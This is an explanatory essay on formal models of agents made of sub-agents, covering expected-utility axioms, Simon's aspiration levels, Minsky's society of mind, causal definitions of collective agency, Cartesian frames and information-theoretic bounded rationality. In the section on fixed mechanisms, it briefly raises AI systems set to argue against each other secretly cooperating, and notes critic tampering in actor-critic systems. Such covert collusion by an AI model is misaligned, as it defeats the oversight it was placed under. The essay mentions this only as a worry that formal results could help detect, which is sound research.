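# Agents built from sub-agents: how formal models handle limited computation and combine preferences

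## What it means to model an agent made of agents

In economics, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that one can usefully describe as choosing actions based on its beliefs and preferences. Many agents have parts that fit the same description. A firm decides which products to launch, its departments push for different products, and the employees in each department pursue their own careers. A part that is itself an agent is a sub-agent, and an agent made of sub-agents is a composite agent. Economists and mathematicians know a great deal about single agents and about separate agents playing against each other, but much less about agents nested inside other agents.

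Someone comes home at six with a report due in the morning. Part of her wants to finish it, and part of her wants to lie on the sofa. Anyone modeling her has to decide whether she is one agent or "she" is only a name for whichever desire is stronger. They also have to decide how her limits affect the choice, since she is tired and will not compare every possible way of spending five hours, and what rule combines two sets of preferences to produce one choice. The same three questions arise in modeling a firm whose engineers want to delay a product and whose sales staff want to ship it.

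### Utilities, improvements and distances

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an expected-utility maximiser picks an option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In this example, the desire to work is a sub-agent that assigns 10 to a finished report, 6 to half a report and 0 to no report. If she works all evening, she has an 80% chance of finishing and a 20% chance of producing nothing usable, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If she stops at half past eight, she is certain to have half a report, worth 6. If only the desire to work counted, she would therefore work all evening. The desire to rest assigns 10 to a whole evening off, 6 to half an evening off and 0 to no time off.

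| Option | Desire to work | Desire to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Work all evening | 8 | 0 |
| Work half the evening, then rest | 6 | 6 |
| Rest all evening | 0 | 10 |
| Sit at the desk reading the news | 1 | 1 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the news to the split evening is one, since both sub-agents gain 5. Moving from a full evening of work to the split evening is not, because the desire to work gets 6 instead of 8. Pareto improvements therefore rule out the news but can't decide among the other three options, because switching from any of them to another makes one sub-agent worse off.

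The zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so adding up the rows does not settle which evening to choose. The totals favor the split evening, with 12 against 10 and 8. But if we multiply the whole "rest" column by three, it still describes the same desire, and resting all evening now scores 30 against 24 for the split evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people who rank three holidays identically, though one regards the top choice as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot. Nothing in their preferences reveals the difference. Any rule that adds utilities across sub-agents needs some further reason for how it scales one sub-agent's utilities relative to another's.

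KL divergence, which also recurs in models of limited computation and in active inference, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are equal. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the sum over outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). If she habitually rests on half of all evenings but rests on three quarters of them this month, the divergence of this month from the habit is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.14, so KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison, unlike distance in the everyday sense.

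### The four axioms behind expected utility

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification for representing an agent's preferences with one number per outcome. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and put four conditions on those preferences.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. She can rank an evening of work against an evening of rest, even if the result is a tie.
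- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If she likes work at least as much as cleaning, and rest at least as much as work, she likes rest at least as much as cleaning.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.
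- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option. If she prefers tea to coffee, a coin toss between tea and water is at least as good as one between coffee and water.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. In the holiday example, if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the indifference fixes Bangkok's utility at 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4. Any two utility functions for the same preferences are stretched or shifted copies of each other.

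A composite agent can violate these axioms even when each of its parts satisfies all four. Suppose a firm's three departments rank three projects A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but if the firm decides by majority vote, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it starts with A, it will pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and has paid three fees. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the best-known argument that a rational agent's preferences must be transitive.

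Completeness has a weaker defence. It isn't obvious that a reasonable person must have a view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, much depends on what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, completeness follows automatically, since the agent will end up doing something, but if it is a judgement about which option is better, the agent may not have made one. Incompleteness is even easier to imagine in a composite agent, because when two sub-agents disagree and neither has authority over the other, there may be no fact about what the whole prefers.

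People who object to continuity usually bring up death. Many say that they wouldn't accept any chance of dying, however small, for $10, and the usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The case against independence is stronger, because the economist Maurice Allais found a case in which ordinary and thoughtful people violate it. In one version, a box holds 100 tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the certain money. But when the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing in both options, many switch to the gamble, even though the change was the same for both. They seem to care about the lottery as a whole, in particular about whether they could have been certain of a prize, and no utility function over the prizes can represent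 that.

### Simon's limited choosers and Minsky's society

Two older bodies of work stand behind most current thinking about composites. One began from the limits of the chooser. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that economists had credited people with computations that nobody had ever seen them perform, and proposed to replace this "global rationality" with something that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. (The phrase "bounded rationality" came two years later, in the book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International.)

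Simon's main device was the aspiration level. A person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes an offer that reaches it, without working out the probability of every future bid. If good offers come easily, the level rises, and if they don't, it falls. Searching only for an acceptable outcome can greatly reduce computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he looked only for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

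In the same paper, Simon noted that a group whose members want different things faces the same formal problem as one person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige. The pay-off in both cases is a list of numbers, with no agreed way to combine them into one. His rule accepts any option for which every number reaches its own threshold. With both thresholds set at 5 in the evening example, only the split evening passes, and nobody has to decide how much rest a page of the report is worth.

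The rule has drawbacks, which Simon admitted. If both thresholds are raised to 7, no option passes, so she has to lower her aspirations or think of new options. If several options pass, she takes the first one she finds, and Simon had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. In a firm, whoever writes the agenda therefore has considerable power. Still, he thought the approach would be most useful when applied to organisations, because if every member of a firm had unlimited rationality, most of the problems of internal structure that managers worry about would disappear.

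Marvin Minsky came to the idea of composite agents through engineering. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the idea to the early 1970s, when Minsky and Seymour Papert had been trying to make a robot copy structures built from children's blocks. No single method could recognise the blocks reliably, and they came to think that a mind must be a large collection of different specialised processes. Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes such a collection in a child at play. In the section *Conflict*, a process named Builder works to make a tower taller while another, Wrecker, works to knock it down. Play-with-Blocks controls both and is itself controlled by Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If the conflict between Builder and Wrecker continues, Play-with-Blocks weakens relative to its rivals, then Play does, and eventually the child goes off to eat. Minsky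 named this the Principle of Non-Compromise, and Nygren reproduces his wording in *Glossary of Terms*. Minsky offered the principle as an assumption and did not test it.

Minsky used the word "agent" for something much simpler than a chooser with beliefs and preferences. In *The World of Blocks* he insisted that no agent may be intelligent, since otherwise the theory would resemble the chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. The theorist must break any part that has to do something complicated into simpler parts. Builder, for example, knows how to build towers when viewed from outside, but inside it is a few switches. So Find and Grasp, two of the processes that Builder relies on, are parts of a mind but not sub-agents, while Eat, Sleep and Play are better candidates.

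### What a theory of composite agents should do

Minsky wanted to explain intelligence in terms of parts that lack it, so the parts had to differ in kind from the whole. Jan Kulveit asks for nearly the reverse in *Hierarchical Agency*, a 2024 post written as a conversation with the language model Claude. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when people had scattered knowledge of war, gambling and board games, and few suspected that one mathematical theory would cover them all. He sets three demands for a theory that would do the same for agents made of agents.

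1. The objects at every level must be of the same type. Kulveit's counterexample is a model in which agents vote and the result is a contract: a contract is not an agent, so the model cannot be applied again one level up.
2. The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels. A composite may gain agency at the expense of its sub-agents, and a corporation may have the goal of making its employees more loyal.
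3. The objects must represent intentions, that is, something like beliefs and goals. Kulveit mentions Cartesian Frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, as a partial success that is better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals.

These criteria are useful for comparing existing models, which tend to fail them in different ways. Majority voting among departments produces a ranking, which seems to be the right type of object, but the ranking can be circular. Simon's thresholds handle disagreement well, but they only sort options into acceptable and unacceptable, so the whole has no finer preferences of its own. Minsky's society has plenty of conflict between levels but, by design, no common type.

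A theory is scale-free if it describes the parts and the whole with the same kind of mathematical object. This is a stronger property than having levels. Richard Ngo, who proposed coalitional agency, pointed out in a comment on Kulveit's post that a theory whose three layers do three different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free.

Not everyone thinks a scale-free theory exists. One commenter on Kulveit's post held that several agents make a poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. This worry seems serious for minds but slight for firms, whose departments uncontroversially contain people who believe and want things. Another commenter cited physics as a warning, since the laws that govern small parts often give way to quite different ones at large scales. Kulveit's demand is somewhat more modest than this objection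 assumes, because two objects of the same type can behave very differently. But it could still fail if what makes a country an agent has no counterpart in a citizen. A third suggestion was that agency comes in degrees, with humans fairly high on the scale and mobs, corporations and countries lower down. A theory would then need some way to express how much of an agent each level is.

Expected-utility theory is one of the two strongest candidates for a model that can describe both an agent and its sub-agents. It describes an agent by two separate functions, a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome, which the agent combines when it chooses. Economists have used the theory for decades to study how such agents bargain, trade and fight, but whether a group of them forms another agent of the same type depends on how the group makes decisions.

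In active inference, which comes from neuroscience, an agent has a preference distribution, a probability distribution that assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. The agent acts to bring about what it predicts, so an agent that likes cats assigns high probability to seeing itself pet one. Kulveit finds the approach attractive because it is an attempt to express everything, including goals, as roughly one type of thing, namely beliefs.

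The cat example comes from *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), which takes the same-type demand literally. It models both agents and composites of agents as probability distributions over outcomes, so a composite can become part of something larger without any change in the mathematics. Lee and colleagues also split a parent agent into sub-agents such as the desires to eat, sleep and play, the same three that compete in Minsky's child. A parent may benefit from joining a group while one of its own desires does badly, and they expect that in general the benefit will not reach every part.

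## When a group of agents counts as one agent

The simplest test for whether a group is an agent is based only on its behaviour. The group passes if we can predict what it does by treating it as an agent. This test comes from the philosophy of mind, where *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a decent player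 who assumes it wants to win can usually narrow the options to about half a dozen.

Dennett considered the objection that the intentional stance makes everything an agent, even the lectern in his lecture room. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replied that this prediction adds nothing, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. He also denied that agency depends on the observer. People can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but how well it works on a given system is an objective fact. For example, Martian physicists might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without mentioning beliefs, but they would miss that countless different movements all count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors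 and have the same effect on the market.

Kulveit applies the same test to composites, looking for systems where the intentional stance is useful on at least two levels. An ant colony as a whole seems to qualify, since it grows and protects its queen, while a random crowd is easier to predict from the people in it. A firm qualifies on both levels. A competitor can reason about what the firm knows and wants to guess whether it will cut prices, and a new employee can reason the same way about each colleague.

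The strongest doubts are about groups that vote. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that parties, courts and committees can pass the test, but Moen (2019) argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that strategic voting often makes them fail. In one of his examples, a party votes on whether emissions cause global warming and on whether, if they do, the party should support cuts. Those two answers determine its position on cuts. Every member believes that emissions cause warming, but two thirds oppose cuts and vote against both premises to make sure the party doesn't support them. The party then officially denies something that all its members believe, and an observer who expected it to believe what the evidence supports would have been wrong.

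List and Pettit's remedy is to make the procedure incentive-compatible, so that each member does best by voting honestly. Moen replies that nobody knows how to do this reliably when the questions are logically connected. His objection is good against treating the party's official statements as its beliefs, but weaker against predicting what the party does, because the party opposes cuts, as most of its members want. Moen's argument also requires individual people to differ from groups, and he argues that nobody contains sub-agents who misreport their views to one another. If people do contain such sub-agents, then others can predict a person quite well even though the person's parts behave strategically.

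### Kosoy's test for a single decision

In a review of Kulveit's post, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a formula for when beliefs and desires explain a choice, which Dennett had not given. In her model, an agent picks from a set of decisions, the world is in one of several possible states, and a known process turns the decision and the state into a probability distribution over outcomes. A belief gives each state a probability, which may depend on the decision. A decision shows intent if some belief and some utility function make it the agent's unique best choice. The best choice must be unique because a utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes every decision a best choice.

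To test whether a group counts as one agent, Kosoy treats the members' decisions as one joint decision and everyone else's decisions as part of the world. In her example, two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip. Both choose to flip, and nothing else is uncertain.

Each player individually has intent. Suppose the first player wants the two results to match and believes that the other will always do the opposite of what she picks. If she chooses either heads or tails, she expects the chance of a match to be 0. If she flips, she expects it to be 1/2, so flipping is uniquely best. A similar argument applies to the second player, who might want the results to differ and expect to be copied.

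The pair has no intent. When both players flip, the four possible results are equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the utilities it assigns to them. An average is never higher than the largest number in it. If the pair assigns 4 to two heads and 0 to everything else, flipping both coins gives 1 and choosing two heads gives 4. If all four utilities are equal, every joint decision ties. Beliefs can't change this, because both players are in the group and there is nothing outside it to be uncertain about.

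Kosoy called the model extremely simplistic, and it too easily counts a group as one agent. If one player chooses heads and the other tails, the pair has collective intent, since a utility function that gives 1 to that result and 0 to the others makes their joint decision uniquely best. This holds even if the players are strangers in different cities. A single decision doesn't show what the pair would have done in different circumstances.

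### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is optimal for blocking the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter swaps the two cheese probabilities and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start choosing left, and that change is the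 evidence that it is an agent.

A causal game is a diagram of such a situation, with nodes for decisions, chance events and utilities, and arrows that show which nodes influence which. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a second layer, in which every ordinary node has a mechanism node that determines how the ordinary node depends on its inputs. For the mouse, the mechanisms are its decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. An arrow runs from the location mechanism to the decision rule, because changing the cheese's usual location changes the rule. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled on its rule, the rule stays the same.

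This definition can give surprising answers. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently for such a heater. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that whether the method identifies an agent can depend on whether the modeller has drawn the mechanism nodes, even though the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same causal model. They prefer a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is, based on predictive accuracy.

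### When one agent can stand in for several

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this approach to groups. They call a mechanism an agent if, in every context, it responds rationally to some utility function. A context is the settings of all the other mechanisms, and responding rationally usually means choosing whatever has the highest expected utility in that context. As with the lectern, any mechanism counts as an agent if the utility function is constant. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts, given the same information. The mouse qualifies because it goes right in one context and left in another.

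The other ingredient is causal abstraction, a way to check whether a simple model faithfully replaces a detailed one. For example, a detailed model of a firm might have a node for each department, and the simple model might have one node for the whole firm.

1. The modeller decides which detailed nodes correspond to each simple node. Some detailed nodes may correspond to none.
2. She writes a rule that translates results. For example, three departmental budgets become one total.
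3. She writes another rule that translates changes to the mechanisms, so that a new bonus scheme in one department becomes a change in what the firm wants.
4. She checks that the order doesn't matter. Making a change in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the change and running the simple model.

The last condition must hold for every change the translation covers, and also when nothing is changed. The abstraction is strong if every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The departments form a collective agent if the firm's single node is an agent in a simple model that meets the conditions.

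Jørgensen and colleagues use this to solve a puzzle about actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither is trying to get reward, but the system as a whole seems to be. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the system might legitimately be described more coarsely as a single reward-seeking agent, but they gave no argument for this.

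Suppose action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.9. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.8, and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for action 0 and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If the good state stops bringing rewards, the predictions become 0.08 and 0.01, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward directly would choose the same action in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities, so the simple model is a strong abstraction and its one agent pursues reward. The proof assumes that the critic always predicts correctly. The simple model has no node for the critic, so it cannot represent the effects of tampering with the critic's predictions.

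Agents with the same utility function do not always form a collective agent, and whether they do can depend on what they expect of each other. For example, two colleagues might each be deciding whether to move to a new calendar program. Both get 2 if they both move, 1 if they both stay and 0 if only one moves. If each responds only to what the other is doing, both moving and both staying are stable, because neither gains by changing alone. A single agent with the same utility function would always choose for both to move, so treating the pair as one agent fails to predict that they may both stay. If each colleague instead assumes that the other will follow, both move and the pair does behave like one agent.

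Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under a strong abstraction, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. First, the parts of the group have fixed mechanisms, which stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. Second, the simple model keeps all the information about the inputs to which those parts respond. This follows because, in a strong abstraction, some change in the detailed model produces each context in the simple model. The parts follow the same rules after every such change, so they respond to a given input in the same way in every context, and so does the whole group.

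The condition about information is easy to overlook. Suppose a road crew always salts the roads in snow and never in rain, and the simple model records both as "bad weather". If snow becomes more common, the crew salts more often in bad weather and appears to have adapted, though its rule has not changed. The theorem is also narrow because it does not cover parts that do adapt, which include most employees and voters. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of the results a fuller theory would contain. They hope such results could help show that AI systems assigned to argue against each other are not secretly cooperating.

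### A simulation of countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues built a simulation to see how much the voting rule affects whether it is accurate to talk about what a country wants. The simulation has 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, which range in size from 99 to 412 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and suffer from the world total. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d vary from person to person.

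The experimenters then lowered citizens' values of a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. For each change, they calculated the equilibrium of the detailed model, in which all the citizens are players. In the simple model, the only players are the five countries, and each has a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country that maximises this function pollutes at the level A/(2B) − (D/B)Q. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in citizens' preferences affect each country's value of A/B, and the experimenters tested it on 500 more. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its original levels.

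They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), citizens report their utility functions, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the median vote. Under random ballot, also called random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

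| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random ballot | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result was certain in advance, apart from estimation error. The citizens' utility functions add up to a function of exactly the form that the simple model assumes, so each country is an agent of that kind. Median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a median would behave like the choice of a single agent. It may have helped that all citizens' preferences came from the same fairly narrow ranges. A country split into two groups with strongly opposed preferences would be a harder test.

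Random ballot did worse than the baseline, but this is weaker evidence against collective agency than it seems. In any one draw, the five chosen citizens behave exactly like five agents with utility functions of the assumed form, but the country has no utility function that stays the same from one draw to the next. The network had to predict one number for each country without knowing which citizens would be drawn, and the baseline's large error suggests that much of the difficulty was due to chance. The formal definition compares whole probability distributions, which the simulation did not try to predict. These results don't show whether random ballot is a good voting rule.

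The assumed form of the country's utility also limits the conclusions. If the simple model predicts badly, the method cannot show whether the country is not an agent or is an agent whose utility function has a different shape. The method also assumes that changes in citizens' preferences affect A/B but not D/B, which Jørgensen and colleagues know to be true only for VCG. Since the citizens vote on a single number, the simulation does not test Moen's objection, which depends on several logically connected questions.

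### Cartesian frames

All these tests check whether a group chooses as an agent would. Cartesian frames describe something more basic, the options that the group and its members have. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each combination of the two. A frame can be written as a matrix with options as rows and states as columns. For example, a firm's engineers might decide whether to test a product, and its sales staff whether to launch it in spring or autumn, while a rival may or may not launch too. There are then eight possible worlds, w1 to w8.

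| The firm's options | Rival launches | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Test, spring | w1 | w2 |
| Test, autumn | w3 | w4 |
| Skip testing, spring | w5 | w6 |
| Skip testing, autumn | w7 | w8 |

An additive sub-agent faces the same environment with fewer options. If the firm promises its customers that it will test everything, it loses the bottom two rows. The firm with the remaining rows is an additive sub-agent of the original firm. Adding the two rows back restores the original.

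A multiplicative sub-agent is a member of a team. The engineers choose only whether to test, so from their point of view the sales staff belong to the environment. Their frame contains the same eight worlds in a different arrangement:

| The engineers' options | Spring, rival launches | Spring, rival waits | Autumn, rival launches | Autumn, rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
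| Skip testing | w5 | w6 | w7 | w8 |

These sub-agents are called multiplicative because the firm's four options are the engineers' two multiplied by the sales staff's two. In general, if a team's options are all the pairs (x, y) with x in X and y in Y, and its environment is Z, then the member who chooses x faces an environment made up of Y and Z. In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020), Garrabrant describes additive sub-agents as having fewer options and multiplicative ones as having less refined options. The engineers can rule out half of the worlds in each column of the firm's matrix, but they can't pick a row on their own.

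Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every sub-agent relation in their framework breaks down into an additive one and a multiplicative one. The post illustrates this with children choosing between baseball and football. Choosing football is an additive step because the group gives up its baseball options. Alice the football player is then a multiplicative sub-agent of the football team, with different options and a different environment from the Alice who would have played baseball.

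Frames satisfy the requirement that parts and wholes be the same type of object, since the firm, the engineers and the firm after its promise are all frames. They also allow a group to have options that none of its members has, whereas in standard theories of voting the group and its members rank the same alternatives. But "sub-agent" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere. The firm after its promise counts as a sub-agent of the firm without being a part of it, and the matrix does not require the engineers to believe or want anything. The framework also takes the boundary between agent and environment as given, while active inference tries to find it from the system's statistics, using what it calls a Markov blanket.

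Engineers and sales staff who want the same launch have the same frames as engineers and sales staff who are trying to ruin each other's plans. This is why Kulveit finds frames better suited to actions than to goals. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the framework operates on actions, not preferences, and that it would need probabilities over environments to express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

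## How limited computation changes choice, alone and in groups

Jørgensen and colleagues count something as an agent only if it responds rationally in every context. Someone too tired to compare all the ways of spending an evening fails that standard, as does a firm whose managers read only the first page of each report. Two theories account for such limits. In bounded optimality, one optimises the program that a given machine runs. In information-theoretic bounded rationality, the agent is penalised for moving away from what it would have done without thinking.

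### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational chess player always makes the move with the highest expected score. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that no program on an ordinary computer can play this way under tournament rules. A program could find the best move by searching every line to the end of the game, but it would run out of time first. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single moves. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility on its machine, given the environments it may face and their probabilities. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Far fewer of them play legal chess, but at least one of those must have the best expected tournament result.

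Nobody knows which program that is, so Russell and Subramanian prove their results for simpler cases, such as a machine that sorts letters and has to read each address before the next letter arrives. In a small example, the machine has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine always has 8 seconds, the best program runs only the slowest rule. But suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds. The slowest rule then finishes in time on only 30% of letters, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule gives the first answer on 50% of letters and the better one on 30%. This is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and no program does better.

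An agent that decides for itself whether further thought is worthwhile must spend thought on that decision, and more on deciding how long to spend on it. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by leaving the optimisation to the designer. The agent just runs the resulting program, which need not contain a utility function.

The drawback is that the best program may depend on small details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as any rival on the original machine. They show how to build a program that meets this standard whatever the deadlines are, provided it is told when time is up. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. In the simplest cases, a machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted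 work.

Programs of this kind can serve as parts of larger programs. The main difficulty is dividing the time among the parts, and Zilberstein and Russell found an efficient way to do this when the parts form a tree with limited branching. These parts are not sub-agents, however, because they have no preferences. The sorting machine's rules, for example, have running times and qualities but no goals.

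### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, leave the machine out of the description. Their agent has a set of options, a utility U(x) for each option x, and a default Q(x), also called a prior, which is the probability that it would pick x without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x). A number β expresses how much deliberation the agent can afford. The agent maximises its decision free energy, which is its expected utility minus a cost for departing from the default:

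F(P) = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The second sum is the KL divergence of P from Q. The free energy here, which takes its name from physics, is different from the expected free energy of active inference. For positive β, four steps give the best P.

1. Multiply each option's default probability by exp(βU(x)), and call the sum of these products Z. Dividing each product by Z gives a new probability distribution, R(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x))/Z.
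2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives U(x) = (1/β) ln(R(x)/Q(x)) + (1/β) ln Z.
3. Put this expression into F(P). The terms with Q cancel, leaving F(P) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/R(x)).
4. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of P from R, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best P is therefore R, and the decision free energy is then (1/β) ln Z.

The agent chooses each option with probability proportional to Q(x) exp(βU(x)). Suppose there are two options, with utilities 1 and 0, and the default gives them equal probability.

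| β | Chance of the better option | Cost of deliberation | Decision free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Very large | 100% | 0 | 1 |

An agent with a β close to 0 follows its default, and one with a very large β maximises expected utility. In between, the default strongly affects the choice. If the default gives the worse of two options a 90% probability, the agent chooses the better one 23% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 5.

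The size of β is meaningful only once the unit of utility is fixed, because tripling every utility changes choice exactly as tripling β does. An economist who wants to know which of two people thinks harder therefore has to compare their utilities first.

The randomness can be a form of caution, even though a coin toss never beats the best option in expected-utility theory. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) prove that maximising decision free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent, who sees the agent's probabilities and then changes the value of each option, but incurs a penalty that rises exponentially with the amount subtracted. At β = 1, if the agent chooses the better option 73% of the time, the opponent's best reply is to subtract 0.38 from that option and add 0.62 to the worse one, so that both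 are worth 0.62. If the agent always chose the better option, the opponent would subtract 0.69 from it.

### Where the cost comes from

Ortega and Braun derive the cost from three assumptions about narrowing a set of possibilities to a smaller one. The cost depends only on the probability of the smaller set given the larger one, it rises as that probability falls, and the total is the same whether the narrowing takes one step or two. Suppose someone is looking for one of eight equally likely drawers. She can first pick the correct half of the cabinet, which has probability 1/2, and then the correct drawer in that half, which has probability 1/4. The costs of these two steps must add up to the cost of picking the drawer directly, which has probability 1/8. Only a logarithm turns products into sums, so the cost of reaching a set with probability p is −(1/β) ln p.

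Ortega and Braun also give a physical argument. Squeezing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −ln p. Turning a train around takes far more work than moving a molecule, but they treat this as a difference in the exchange rate between information and energy. In the formula for decision free energy, 1/β is the exchange rate between information and utility.

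*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) connects the cost to search. In its example, someone draws straws at random from a huge heap until she finds one long enough. If a fraction p of the straws are long enough, she needs 1/p draws on average, so −ln p is the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

A similar search produces exactly the choice probabilities derived above, without computing Z. The agent draws an option from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example with β = 1, it always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 37% of the time, so it ends up with the better one in 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37), or 73%, of cases. This is close to Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option, except that chance partly determines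 what is acceptable. The number of draws depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options. When Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options, the number of draws rose roughly in proportion to β, while each further draw added less utility.

The agent in this account tries to find the best option until its resources run out. It never calculates whether more thought is worthwhile, so there is no regress. To an observer, its choices look as if it were maximising decision free energy.

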